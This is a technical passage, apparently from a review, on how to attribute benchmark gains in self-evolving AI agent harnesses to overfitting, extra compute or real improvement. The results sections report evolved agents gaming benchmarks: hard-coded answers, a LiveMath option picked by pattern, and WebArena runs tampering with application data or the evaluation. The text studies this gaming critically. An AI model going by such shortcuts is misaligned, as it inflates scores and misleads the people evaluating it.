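An ablation can show that an edit raised the score without showing what kind of improvement it made. The DGM's winning lineage includes an edit that collects up to three patches for each task and picks one. Suppose careful tests show that this edit adds 5 points. The agent may have become better at fixing bugs, or it may just benefit from having three attempts, in which case the seed could gain the same 5 points by trying three times. An edit can also raise the score through a shortcut, or by changing a few numbers that an automatic tuner could have set just as well.

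### Harness-Delta Attribution

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (HDA; Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides a gain on the search set into overfitting (O), test-time scaling (T) and a remainder that may be a generalizable improvement (G). It does this by comparing the seed $H_0$ and the final variant $\hat H$ with two other agents.

The analysis starts with a paired significance test of the final variant against the seed, and stops if the gain could be noise. Otherwise, an analysis agent compares their computation per task, in model calls or tokens. It then builds a compute-matched seed, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$, which keeps the seed's harness but uses as much computation as the final variant. For example, if the final variant makes ten times as many calls, the seed could attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. If the final variant uses no more computation than the seed, the seed stays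 as it is.

The analysis agent also searches the final variant's code, prompts and logs for shortcuts. Some are blatant, such as hard-coded answers and lookup tables. Others are rules of thumb that work only because of how the benchmark's tasks were built. The analysis agent disables each shortcut with the smallest possible change and keeps all the other edits, which produces the neutralized variant $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$. A person must approve both the compute matching and the neutralization.

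With $S$ for the score on the search set, the three parts are

$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}),$$
$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0),$$
$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}).$$

They always add up to the whole gain, $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$. O is the removal effect of all the detected shortcuts together, and T is the addition effect of extra computation on the seed.

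One of the SWE-bench Verified runs contained all three. Its final variant solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks than the seed, a gain of 27.1 points. The variant's harness warned the agent whenever a patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because most successful patches on the search tasks had been short. That rule could discourage correct but longer patches on other tasks, so Ding and colleagues disabled it. The final variant also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the seed. The reported shares of the gain are 23% for O, 23% for T and 54% for G, or three, three and seven tasks. The seven tasks in G, the remainder, may be partly due to a more widely useful edit that told the agent when a command had failed to change any file.

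### Results in 25 settings

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolutionary framework. Sixteen used Meta-Harness, which rewrites the harness code, six used SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions, and three used AHE. The agents ran on 11 models, from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to Claude Opus 4.8.

The gain was significant in 21 settings. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of it and extra computation 14%, leaving 32% explained by neither. Shortcuts and extra computation together explained more than half of the gain in 14 settings. The average published percentages for each source differ between benchmarks.

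| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Shortcuts (O) | Extra computation (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The overall average therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings. Weighting each benchmark equally would lower the share of shortcuts to 44% and raise the share of computation to 22%. Neither figure is a good estimate for an evolved agent on another benchmark.

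CREATE rewards a large pool of good and varied answers, so calling the model more times can easily raise the score. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness evolved a harness that makes 20 calls per question, and the seed recovered 49% of that harness's gain when given the same amount of compute. SkillOpt cannot add calls because it edits only the instructions, and neither of its CREATE runs produced a significant gain.

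### A household agent that never calls its model

In the ALFWorld run for Qwen3.5-0.8B, Meta-Harness enlarged the harness from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate on the 50 search games rose from 0% to 100%. The new harness never calls the model. It matches the task against fixed sentence patterns and looks up where each of 47 objects is likely to be. It then follows the steps for the household chore, such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it.

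Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these edits, so the score measures a program written by a much stronger model. HDA puts the whole gain under O. Asking only which edits raised the score would correctly identify the lookup table and the recipes, but it wouldn't show how to make an agent with a small model more capable.

The program finishes its chores, which is enough for someone who needs only these games solved. But it relies on the exact wording of the tasks and on a fixed list of objects, so a slightly different description could make it fail.

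### An answer that is always right

LiveMath tests research-level mathematics with multiple-choice questions. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option reads "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven." It is the right answer all 21 times, so an agent that chooses it whenever it appears scores at least 60%.

All three frameworks produced agents that use this shortcut. Meta-Harness evolved code that looks for the sentence and returns that option before any call to the model. SkillOpt made the option the default choice in its instructions, and AHE added a rule about it to the system prompt. The same shortcut appeared in other experiments. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) prints an evolved instruction file that describes this option as the "canonical correct choice" in many prompts.

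The edit raised the score in every case, so its recurrence in separate searches doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Why held-out scores missed both

A held-out set reveals overfitting only if the shortcut stops working there. The LiveMath option also appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and is right every time. The evolved agent with Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 60% on the held-out set overall, but it got all 53 of these questions right and only 22 of the other 71 (31%). *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) also separates the questions with this option from the rest, and warns against reading gains on LiveMath as a general increase in mathematical ability. Splitting the results this way requires no new runs, but someone has to suspect the option first.

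To make the held-out ALFWorld games different, Ding and colleagues kept bedrooms and three of the six kinds of chore, including cooling, out of the search games. The program still won 93.3% of the held-out games, and it includes a recipe for cooling. Opus 4.8, which wrote the edits, was given no logs of cooling games, so the recipe probably came from material about the benchmark in its training data. Keeping tasks out of the search doesn't make them new to a model that was already trained on material about them.

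Choosing the final variant by its score on separate validation tasks, rather than by its search score, was only a partial remedy. It raised Meta-Harness's average held-out score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same option. Across all 16 Meta-Harness settings, it raised the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six.

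A different benchmark is a stricter test. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to evolve a coding harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where its score improved. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE v1.1, its score fell by 4.1 points, because newly solved tasks added 12.7 points and newly failed ones subtracted 16.8.

### How far to trust the three percentages

O counts only the shortcuts that the analysis agent finds and can disable without damaging the rest of the harness. Ding and colleagues therefore treat O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on generalizable improvement. G can also include luck, because the search picked the final variant for its high score and neither O nor T accounts for that selection.

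This probably matters for two of the SWE-bench settings. HDA puts 100% of their gains under G, yet both final variants did worse than the seed on held-out tasks. One of the gains was 8.3 points, or four of 48 tasks. HDA tests significance with a paired bootstrap, which draws new sets of 48 tasks from the original ones with replacement and checks how often the gain disappears. If the variant fixed four tasks and broke none, a new set would miss all four only 1.5% of the time, so the gain would pass at the usual 5% level. An exact sign test on the same four tasks gives p = 0.125. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the selection of the final variant. *RRSI* (2026) repeats each whole search from the same seed, which is a useful check because a second search would take a different path.

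HDA also doesn't test O, T and G for significance separately. In the SWE-bench example with a gain of 13 tasks, O and T are based on three tasks each, and either could easily be noise.

Interactions between changes also make gains hard to attribute. Suppose the seed scores 40%, extra attempts alone raise it to 44%, a new search tool alone raises it to 46%, and both together raise it to 56%. T is 4 points and G is 12, although the tool alone adds only 6. The other 6 points come from the interaction, and HDA counts them in G because it measures the effect of extra attempts on the seed. Interactions with a shortcut count towards O. If a shortcut works only in combination with a useful new tool, disabling it also removes whatever the two achieved together, so O can be larger than the shortcut's effect on its own.

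The published percentages are capped, which obscures some of these results. Ding and colleagues limit O to between 0% and 100% of the gain, limit T to whatever share O leaves, and assign the rest to G. On CREATE with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the compute-matched seed beat the final variant. The table reports this as 100% for T and 0% for G, but the uncapped G is negative, so the evolved harness made worse use of its calls than the seed did. The caps can also make T look too small in settings where shortcuts explain nearly all of the gain. Reporting the differences in points alongside the percentages avoids both problems.

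The two decisions that people approve can also change the answer. Matching the budget requires a rule for combining the seed's attempts. A real agent could take a majority vote, but counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes assumes a perfect judge. If the final variant has no such judge, the second rule inflates T. In AHE's run on CREATE, the evolved agent made an average of 2.46 calls per question, and the matched seed got three, about a fifth more.

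Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. A rule that food is usually on a countertop or in the fridge would help in many real kitchens, but HDA treats such rules as overfitting in ALFWorld. Having two people independently neutralize the same harness would show how much O depends on the reviewer.

HDA is also limited because it disables shortcuts only in the final variant. Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations, which affects both the seed and the variant. The difference matters in *DarwinX*, where the seed took more shortcuts than the evolved agent. An audit on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks in web applications, found that runs bypassing the application, for instance by tampering with the application's data or the evaluation, fell from 293 to 17 over the evolution.

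| | Seed | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All successes | 53.0% | 94.4% | 41.4 points |
| Only successes that passed the audit | 43.5% | 93.0% | 49.5 points |

Removing shortcuts from both agents increased the gain. If the audit had covered only the evolved agent, the gain would have seemed to shrink to 40.0 points.

### Repeated sampling against harness evolution

Unless the seed agent is given the same compute, it is hard to rule out that a gain comes from extra computation. *DarwinX* argues that extra computation does not explain its gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The evolved agent used about 380,000 tokens on the six tasks that only it solved, compared with the seed's 89,000, but the number of turns hardly changed on the 69 tasks that both agents solved. The paper takes this as a sign that the harness directs effort where it is needed.

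But an agent that simply kept trying until its answer passed a check would show the same pattern, because it would stop early on easy tasks and use more computation on the hard ones it eventually solved. The results table also lists the seed at the model's default effort setting and the evolved agent at high effort. A comparison with the seed at high effort, using the same number of tokens, would be more convincing.

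Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran this kind of control on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave every method five attempts per task and the same simple starting harness, which had only a shell tool. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement lets the agent revise its previous attempt. Harness evolution uses the attempts to test successive versions of a single harness shared by all tasks, and they used AHE for this. A fourth method, "harness scaling", rewrites the harness separately for each task.

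The table averages the scores of three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini), each run twice. In the column without tests, the agents had to judge their own work. In the other, they could see the benchmark's test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
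| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, parallel sampling beat harness evolution by 4.9 points. This is a little over two standard errors if the ratio of run-to-run noise to binomial error is the same as in the SWE-bench experiments. With tests, the lead was 3.0 points, which could be noise. The paper also compares parallel sampling's 82.0% with harness evolution's pass@1 of 69.7%, but this is unfair because parallel sampling's successful attempts had already been selected using the tests, while the 69.7% is an average over all attempts.

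A matched-budget comparison also ignores the main advantage of a good evolved harness, which is that it can be reused on new tasks without further search. Parallel sampling needs five attempts for every new task, so evolution could lose this comparison and still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, selecting a version on another 10 and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few tasks and two runs per model, noise between runs alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points either way, so a modest benefit is still possible. Doubling the search budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help on the held-out tasks either.

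The edits suggest why little carried over. When the system rewrote the harness for a single task, it mostly wrote down facts about that task, such as which version of a program to install or how to count the tokens in one dataset. Such notes can turn a failure into a success on the second attempt, but they don't help with other tasks.

Gideoni and colleagues found similar results when they matched the cost of the search itself. On nine mathematical problems, each with a budget of $20, they compared ShinkaEvolve with a simple method that shows the language model random earlier programs, without favoring high scorers. The simple method did at least as well on six of the nine. Expert hints in the prompt also mattered. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the best known result from earlier work in all three runs with its default prompt, which includes such hints, but in only one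 of three without them. If two searches use different prompts, some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the hints.

### Long games, where rewriting the harness helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. They therefore compared harness scaling with sequential refinement on long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback.

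ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games without instructions. For each level an agent completes, it gets credit in proportion to the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human earns a quarter of the credit. Over 25 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep and revise notes during the game, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions.

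In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols but misread their size and shape. With notes alone, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write code, it built a tool that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and used it to finish all six levels in 256 actions.

This looks like a real improvement in how the agent plays, but extra computation may still explain part of the gain. Both agents could take up to 2,000 game actions, but neither the limit nor the score counted reasoning or tool calls. With the full harness, the agents ran their own tools 132 to 197 times per game. A comparison at equal token budgets would show how much of the gain remains.

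EdgeBench's simulation games provide a stricter comparison because each agent had 12 hours, including the time it spent rewriting its harness. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains are smaller and come from five games with two runs each. In both benchmarks the agent adapts its harness to one game at a time, so the results don't show that any of these edits would help in another game.

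### The tuning gap

The edits recorded in EvoTrace often combine new code with changed numbers, and Pelleriti and colleagues measured how far the numbers alone could go. They write a program as a structure $s$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and define the tuning gap of a mid-run program with structure $s_0$ as

$$\Delta(s_0) = f^*_{\text{evo}} - \max_\theta f(s_0(\theta)),$$

where $f^*_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score the whole search reached. A large positive gap means that the search found something that tuning this program could not match. A gap of zero or less means that tuning was enough.

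To estimate the maximum, a language model picks up to eight numbers in the program worth adjusting, such as step sizes and cooling rates, and proposes a range for each. An automatic tuner then tests 24 settings without changing the program's structure. The first eight are random, and the tuner chooses the other 16 by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings are promising.

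Tuning raised the scores of 22 of 36 mid-run programs, left eight unchanged and lowered six. Pelleriti and colleagues also compared 15 tuned programs with the final best score of the run each came from. Thirteen matched or beat it, with a median lead of 0.025. In the most extreme case, a search reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a tuned program from the middle of that search scored 0.886.

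Stepwise credit would assign the later rises in such a run to the edits that came with them, including any new algorithms. The tuning result shows that the run could usually have reached the same score without those algorithms. A late structural edit may have caused the gain in the sense that removing it from the final program would lower the score a lot, even though the search didn't need it to reach that score.

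The comparison sets a tuned early program against a final program that nobody tuned in the same way, so it doesn't show that the late structural edits were worthless. Suppose a mid-run program scores 0.80 and reaches 0.90 with tuning, and the final program scores 0.90. The new structure adds 0.07 if tuning raises the final program to 0.97, and nothing if tuning leaves it at 0.90. The published comparison is the same in both cases, so crediting a structural edit fairly requires tuning the versions from before and after the edit with the same budget.

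The result also depends on which numbers the program exposes and on the ranges the language model proposes. Pelleriti and colleagues limit their conclusion to the mathematical tasks, where an evaluation costs little. A coding agent's adjustable numbers might include time limits and the number of retries, and testing 24 settings on 60 tasks would cost about $8,400 at the DGM's price. Given the run-to-run noise estimated earlier for 60 tasks, the best-scoring of 24 equally good settings would appear about 9 points better than it is, so it would need fresh runs before a comparison with an evolved agent. More retries also use more computation, so a tuner that raises their number could produce a gain that HDA would count under T.

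## Effects that change with the model and the tasks

Every effect measured so far is specific to one base model, one set of tasks and one scoring rule. For example, the DGM's edit for condensing older messages may have no effect on a model whose context is long enough for every task. A final check that fixes mistakes but takes time can raise the score under a generous time limit and lower it under a strict one. The removal effect of an edit $e$ should therefore be written $f_{m,D}(E) - f_{m,D}(E \setminus \{e\})$, where $m$ is the model and $D$ is the set of tasks with its scoring rule.

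The effect can change even if the edit works in the same way everywhere. Xia and colleagues write the net change in the score as

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q,$$

where $p_0$ is the score without the edit, $r$ the share of failures it fixes and $q$ the share of successes it breaks. Suppose an edit fixes 20% of failures and breaks 5% of successes. It adds 15 points to an agent that solves 20% of its tasks and 7.5 points to one that solves half, but costs an agent at 90% 2.5 points. A strong agent has few failures to fix and many successes to lose.

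### The DGM's agents with other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agents with models and benchmarks that the search had not used. They evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and scored the agents in the Polyglot run with OpenAI's o3-mini. The last column shows each gain divided by its unpaired standard error.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Seed | Evolved agent | Gain in standard errors |
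|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 3.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 0.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 0.3 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 1.1 |

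The SWE-bench agent clearly outperformed the seed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Polyglot, and probably did with o3-mini. Lucky runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't have inflated these scores, because the other models' runs weren't used to select the agent. But the 200 SWE-bench tasks were the ones used in the search, so the first two rows test only the change of model.

The Polyglot agent, by contrast, solved about three more of the 225 Polyglot tasks than the seed with either Claude model, and nine more of 200 on SWE-bench. All three gains could be noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, but their Polyglot figures give little support for this. With o3-mini, the same agent had gained 16.5 points, about 15 more than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference of 2.6 standard errors.

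On SWE-bench, the size of the gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 30.5 points more than o3-mini, a difference of nearly five standard errors. The seed may be part of the reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better with it than its predecessor had, so the seed was probably a poor fit for the newer model, and the evolved harness may have removed an obstacle rather than added a skill. Liu and colleagues report a similar case for the Mendel Gödel Machine. With their seed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 45.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the smaller Qwen model used in the search solved 68.3%. The evolved harness raised DeepSeek's score to 75.0%, three times the gain in the original setting.

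Moving the agent from SWE-bench to Polyglot seems to have changed the model as well as the benchmark, because the seed's 14.2% is its score with o3-mini. The transferred agent still scored within two points of the one evolved on Polyglot. The edits both agents share, such as string replacement, are the obvious candidates for what carried over, but nobody has tested them separately in the new setting.

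### AHE's harness on other models

*Agentic Harness Engineering* describes a similar test on Terminal-Bench 2. The harness that AHE had evolved with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort stayed fixed while the model changed.

| Model | Seed | Evolved harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |
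| GPT-5.4, medium effort | – | – | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | – | – | 2.3 |

If each version ran twice, as during the evolution, and the noise ratio is the same as before, each gain has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Only DeepSeek's gain is more than twice that. The average of all five gains, 5.2 points, is about three times its own standard error, so the harness very likely helps other models on these tasks. But the same 89 tasks shaped the harness, and its memory contains lessons from failures on them, which could help any model.

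The paper suggests that models with more room to improve rely more on the harness, but the data are too noisy to show this. DeepSeek's lead over the GPT-5.4 settings is about 1.5 standard errors, and Gemini, which had the most room to improve, gained only half as much as DeepSeek.

GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at high effort, but only 2.3 at both medium and extra-high. The paper's explanation is that the evolution had fitted the step budget and time limit to high effort. At extra-high effort, more attempts run out of time, and the scoring rule counts these as failures. This is plausible, but so is selection bias, which could have inflated the gain at high effort but not the other two.

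The gain in success rate almost disappeared on a different benchmark. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks. The agent solved four more Django tasks and two fewer scikit-learn tasks, but these changes are too small to show where the harness helps. With one run of each version, the 95% interval for the overall change is roughly −3 to +4 points. A small benefit is still possible, but one as large as the original 7.3 points is unlikely.

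The attribution changes if the score measures token use. On SWE-bench, the evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens per attempt than the seed (461,000 instead of 526,000). An edit that produced this saving would get no credit for it under pass@1.

### What moving a whole harness can't show

All these tests transfer all the edits together, so if a harness gains 5 points with each of two models, the gains could come from different edits. As in group tests, the edits' effects could also cancel out and leave a total near zero.

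*Agentic Harness Engineering* doesn't have enough data to support its conclusion that tools, middleware and memory transfer across tasks and models while written strategy in the prompt does not. It measured the four parts separately only with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. It tested SWE-bench and other models only with the complete harness, so the prompt could be what helped DeepSeek, one of those models.

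The same limit applies to other transfer results. A harness evolved with GPT-5.4 in *HarnessCompass* raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports gains of 3.8 to 23.3 points when six other models used a harness evolved with GPT-5.3-Codex. The paper cautions that these gains don't prove the changes are free of model-specific quirks.

### Writing useful edits and profiting from them

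The model matters both as the writer of the edits and as the agent that uses them, and one model can fill both roles. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two roles independently, pairing seven models as writers with up to six as agents on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (tasks that require calls to several online tools) and SkillsBench (86 tasks from varied fields). The agent worked through the tasks in batches, and after each batch the writer revised the harness. Each task's score came only from the harness that existed before the writer saw that task's log.

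Each writer, the model that writes the edits, is scored by the average gain of three fixed agents that use its edits. The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on every benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, led on SkillsBench with 3.8 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 2.3. On SWE-bench, the seven writers ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points, about the spread that noise would produce among equally good writers. Stronger models had no visible advantage as writers, though small differences could still exist.

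The agents differed far more. Their benefit is the largest gain they achieved with any of three writers.

| Agent | SWE-bench score before evolution | Largest gain (points) | SkillsBench attempts that load a skill | Of these, attempts that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
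| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

The two middling models gained most on SWE-bench. Taking the best of three writers inflates the small gains at the bottom of the table. Haiku's score changed by −1.0, +2.4 and −0.6 points with the three writers, so it may not have benefited at all. The gains of 15 to 20 points are much too large for this inflation to matter.

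Lin and colleagues attribute the small gain of Qwen3-32B, the weakest model, to two failures. It often doesn't load the skill it needs. In one case it named the right skill but put the request inside a longer message, which the system rejected. When it does load a skill, it tends to stop following its instructions as the task goes on. A judging model rated its adherence at 0.52 just after loading and 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

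These failures don't fully explain the pattern on SWE-bench. Qwen3-235B gained the most there, yet on SkillsBench it followed only 35% of the skills it loaded and gained 1.1 points.

*HarnessX* (2026) and Lin and colleagues' paper agree better than their descriptions of "weak" models suggest. The weakest agent in *HarnessX*, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most on three benchmarks, which seems to contradict the result for weak models. But on SWE-bench that agent started at 23.6% and gained 18.2 points, and both figures lie between those of Lin and colleagues' two middling models.

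The experiment can't show whether a model gained little because it used good edits badly or because it received worse ones. Each pair of writer and agent produced its own harness, and the agent's failures shaped the edits. Separating the two explanations would require running every agent with the same finished harness. The loading rates also matter when deciding which skills to keep. If a model never opens a skill, removing the skill's text will barely change its score, but deleting the skill for that reason could deprive a stronger model of something valuable.

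### Local gains with wider losses

Tasks within one benchmark can differ as much as two benchmarks do. The robot agent in *DynaHarness* performs 40 household tasks, each from 20 starting positions. One edit made the agent use a recovery movement in more situations. The success rate rose from 55.8% to 61.7% on the six tasks the edit targeted, and four control tasks showed no net change. In the full evaluation of 800 attempts, however, the success rate fell from 72.75% to 70.75%, so the developers kept the old version.

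Neither the edit's intended benefit nor its harmful side effects are well established. The targeted gain was seven successes in 120 attempts. Nearly all the losses fell in one group of ten tasks, and when the developers later reran both versions on that group, each succeeded 153 times out of 200. Keeping the old version was a cautious decision under uncertainty and doesn't prove that the edit did damage.

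The evidence is much firmer for another edit, which extended a method for placing objects inside a microwave to every surface on a fixture, including a flat stove hob. The edit passed its targeted test. In the full evaluation, however, successes on five tasks that involve placing something on the hob fell from 80 out of 100 to 1, because the agent now tried to insert objects into a space 5 mm high. This loss would not have shown up on a test set without those tasks. Undoing the edit restored performance on all five.

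### An edit's profile across tasks

A single average hides such patterns, so it helps to report an edit's effect on each type of task. If $\delta_g$ is the effect on type $g$ and $w_g$ is that type's share of a benchmark, the overall effect is

$$\Delta_D(e) = \sum_g w_g\,\delta_g(e).$$

Suppose line-range viewing raises the score by 20 points on tasks with long files and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. The overall score then rises by 4.6 points on a benchmark where 30% of tasks have long files, and falls by 0.9 points on one where only 5% do. The edit has the same effect on each type of task in both benchmarks, so someone who knew the profile could have predicted both results. Predicting the result for a different model would require new measurements, because the $\delta_g$ can change too.

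The Mendel Gödel Machine, which also mixes lineages, uses a profile of the agent to choose edits. Liu and colleagues call this profile a reaction norm, a term from biology for how the traits of one genotype vary across environments. The agent reads its logs from two tasks, at least one of which it failed, and looks for a weakness that explains both, rather than reading the log of just one failure.

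They explain why this helps with a simple model in which each task needs several capabilities and the agent fails if any is defective. Say one failed task needs capabilities 1 to 4 and another needs 3 to 6. If a single defect caused both failures, it must be in 3 or 4, so a random guess between them is right half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when looking at one failure alone. If the failures had separate causes, the comparison suggests the wrong capabilities. Two logs also give little evidence of where the agent is weak, given how much results vary between runs.

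A profile of the agent shows where it fails, but measuring what an edit changed takes repeated paired runs with and without the edit. In Xia and colleagues' comparison of four methods on DeepSWE, separating recoveries from new failures showed that the methods differed mainly in the failures they introduced. The evolved harnesses recovered similar amounts, 11.5 to 13.3 points, but lost between 9.7 and 16.8 points through new failures.

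### Repeating the removals

To test whether the gains credited to particular edits hold for other models and tasks, researchers need to remove the same edits from the same final variant under several models and on several sets of tasks. Existing studies each do part of this.

*EffGen* (2026) removed components from an agent framework running on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and averaged the scores over 13 benchmarks. The table gives the loss in points.

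| Component removed | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | 9.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Routing | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

Prompt optimization matters most for the smallest model and routing for the largest, and the paper's results with Qwen2.5 models show the same pattern. Testing only one size would have produced a ranking of the components that was wrong for other sizes. These components were part of the framework's design, not products of an evolutionary search.

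In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added handwritten components one at a time to a simple coding harness, using Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 200 tasks that ask for a whole program. Better file tools and specialised helper agents gave the most stable gains, while compressing the context and adding general-purpose helpers could lower the score. The study also compared two complete harnesses with ten models on three benchmarks. The more complex harness mainly helped weaker models fix bugs, but on open-ended tasks the stronger models benefited. Which models a harness helps can therefore depend on the task.

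*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) comes closer to testing evolved edits, because it removes parts of harnesses evolved for Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B. But each model had its own harness, so a difference in results could come from the model or from the edits.

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent would suit the full experiment. Its six edits form three groups that a researcher can remove independently: the file-editing changes, the retry changes and the summaries. Testing the seed, the final variant and the three reduced variants with three models on two benchmarks gives 30 combinations. Detecting a 10-point difference between two models in the effect of removing one group takes about 360 runs per combination, twice as many as detecting a single effect of that size. The full 10,800 runs would cost roughly $63,000 at the DGM's price.

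The time limit should suit each model, or a slow model will seem to gain from any edit that saves time. At least one benchmark should be one that the search did not use. If removing the file-editing changes lowers the score by about 15 points in every setting, they deserve general credit, but if it lowers the score by 15 points with Claude and not at all with o3-mini, they deserve credit only with Claude. Retesting only the groups that mattered in the original setting would take fewer runs, but would miss any group that matters only with another model.
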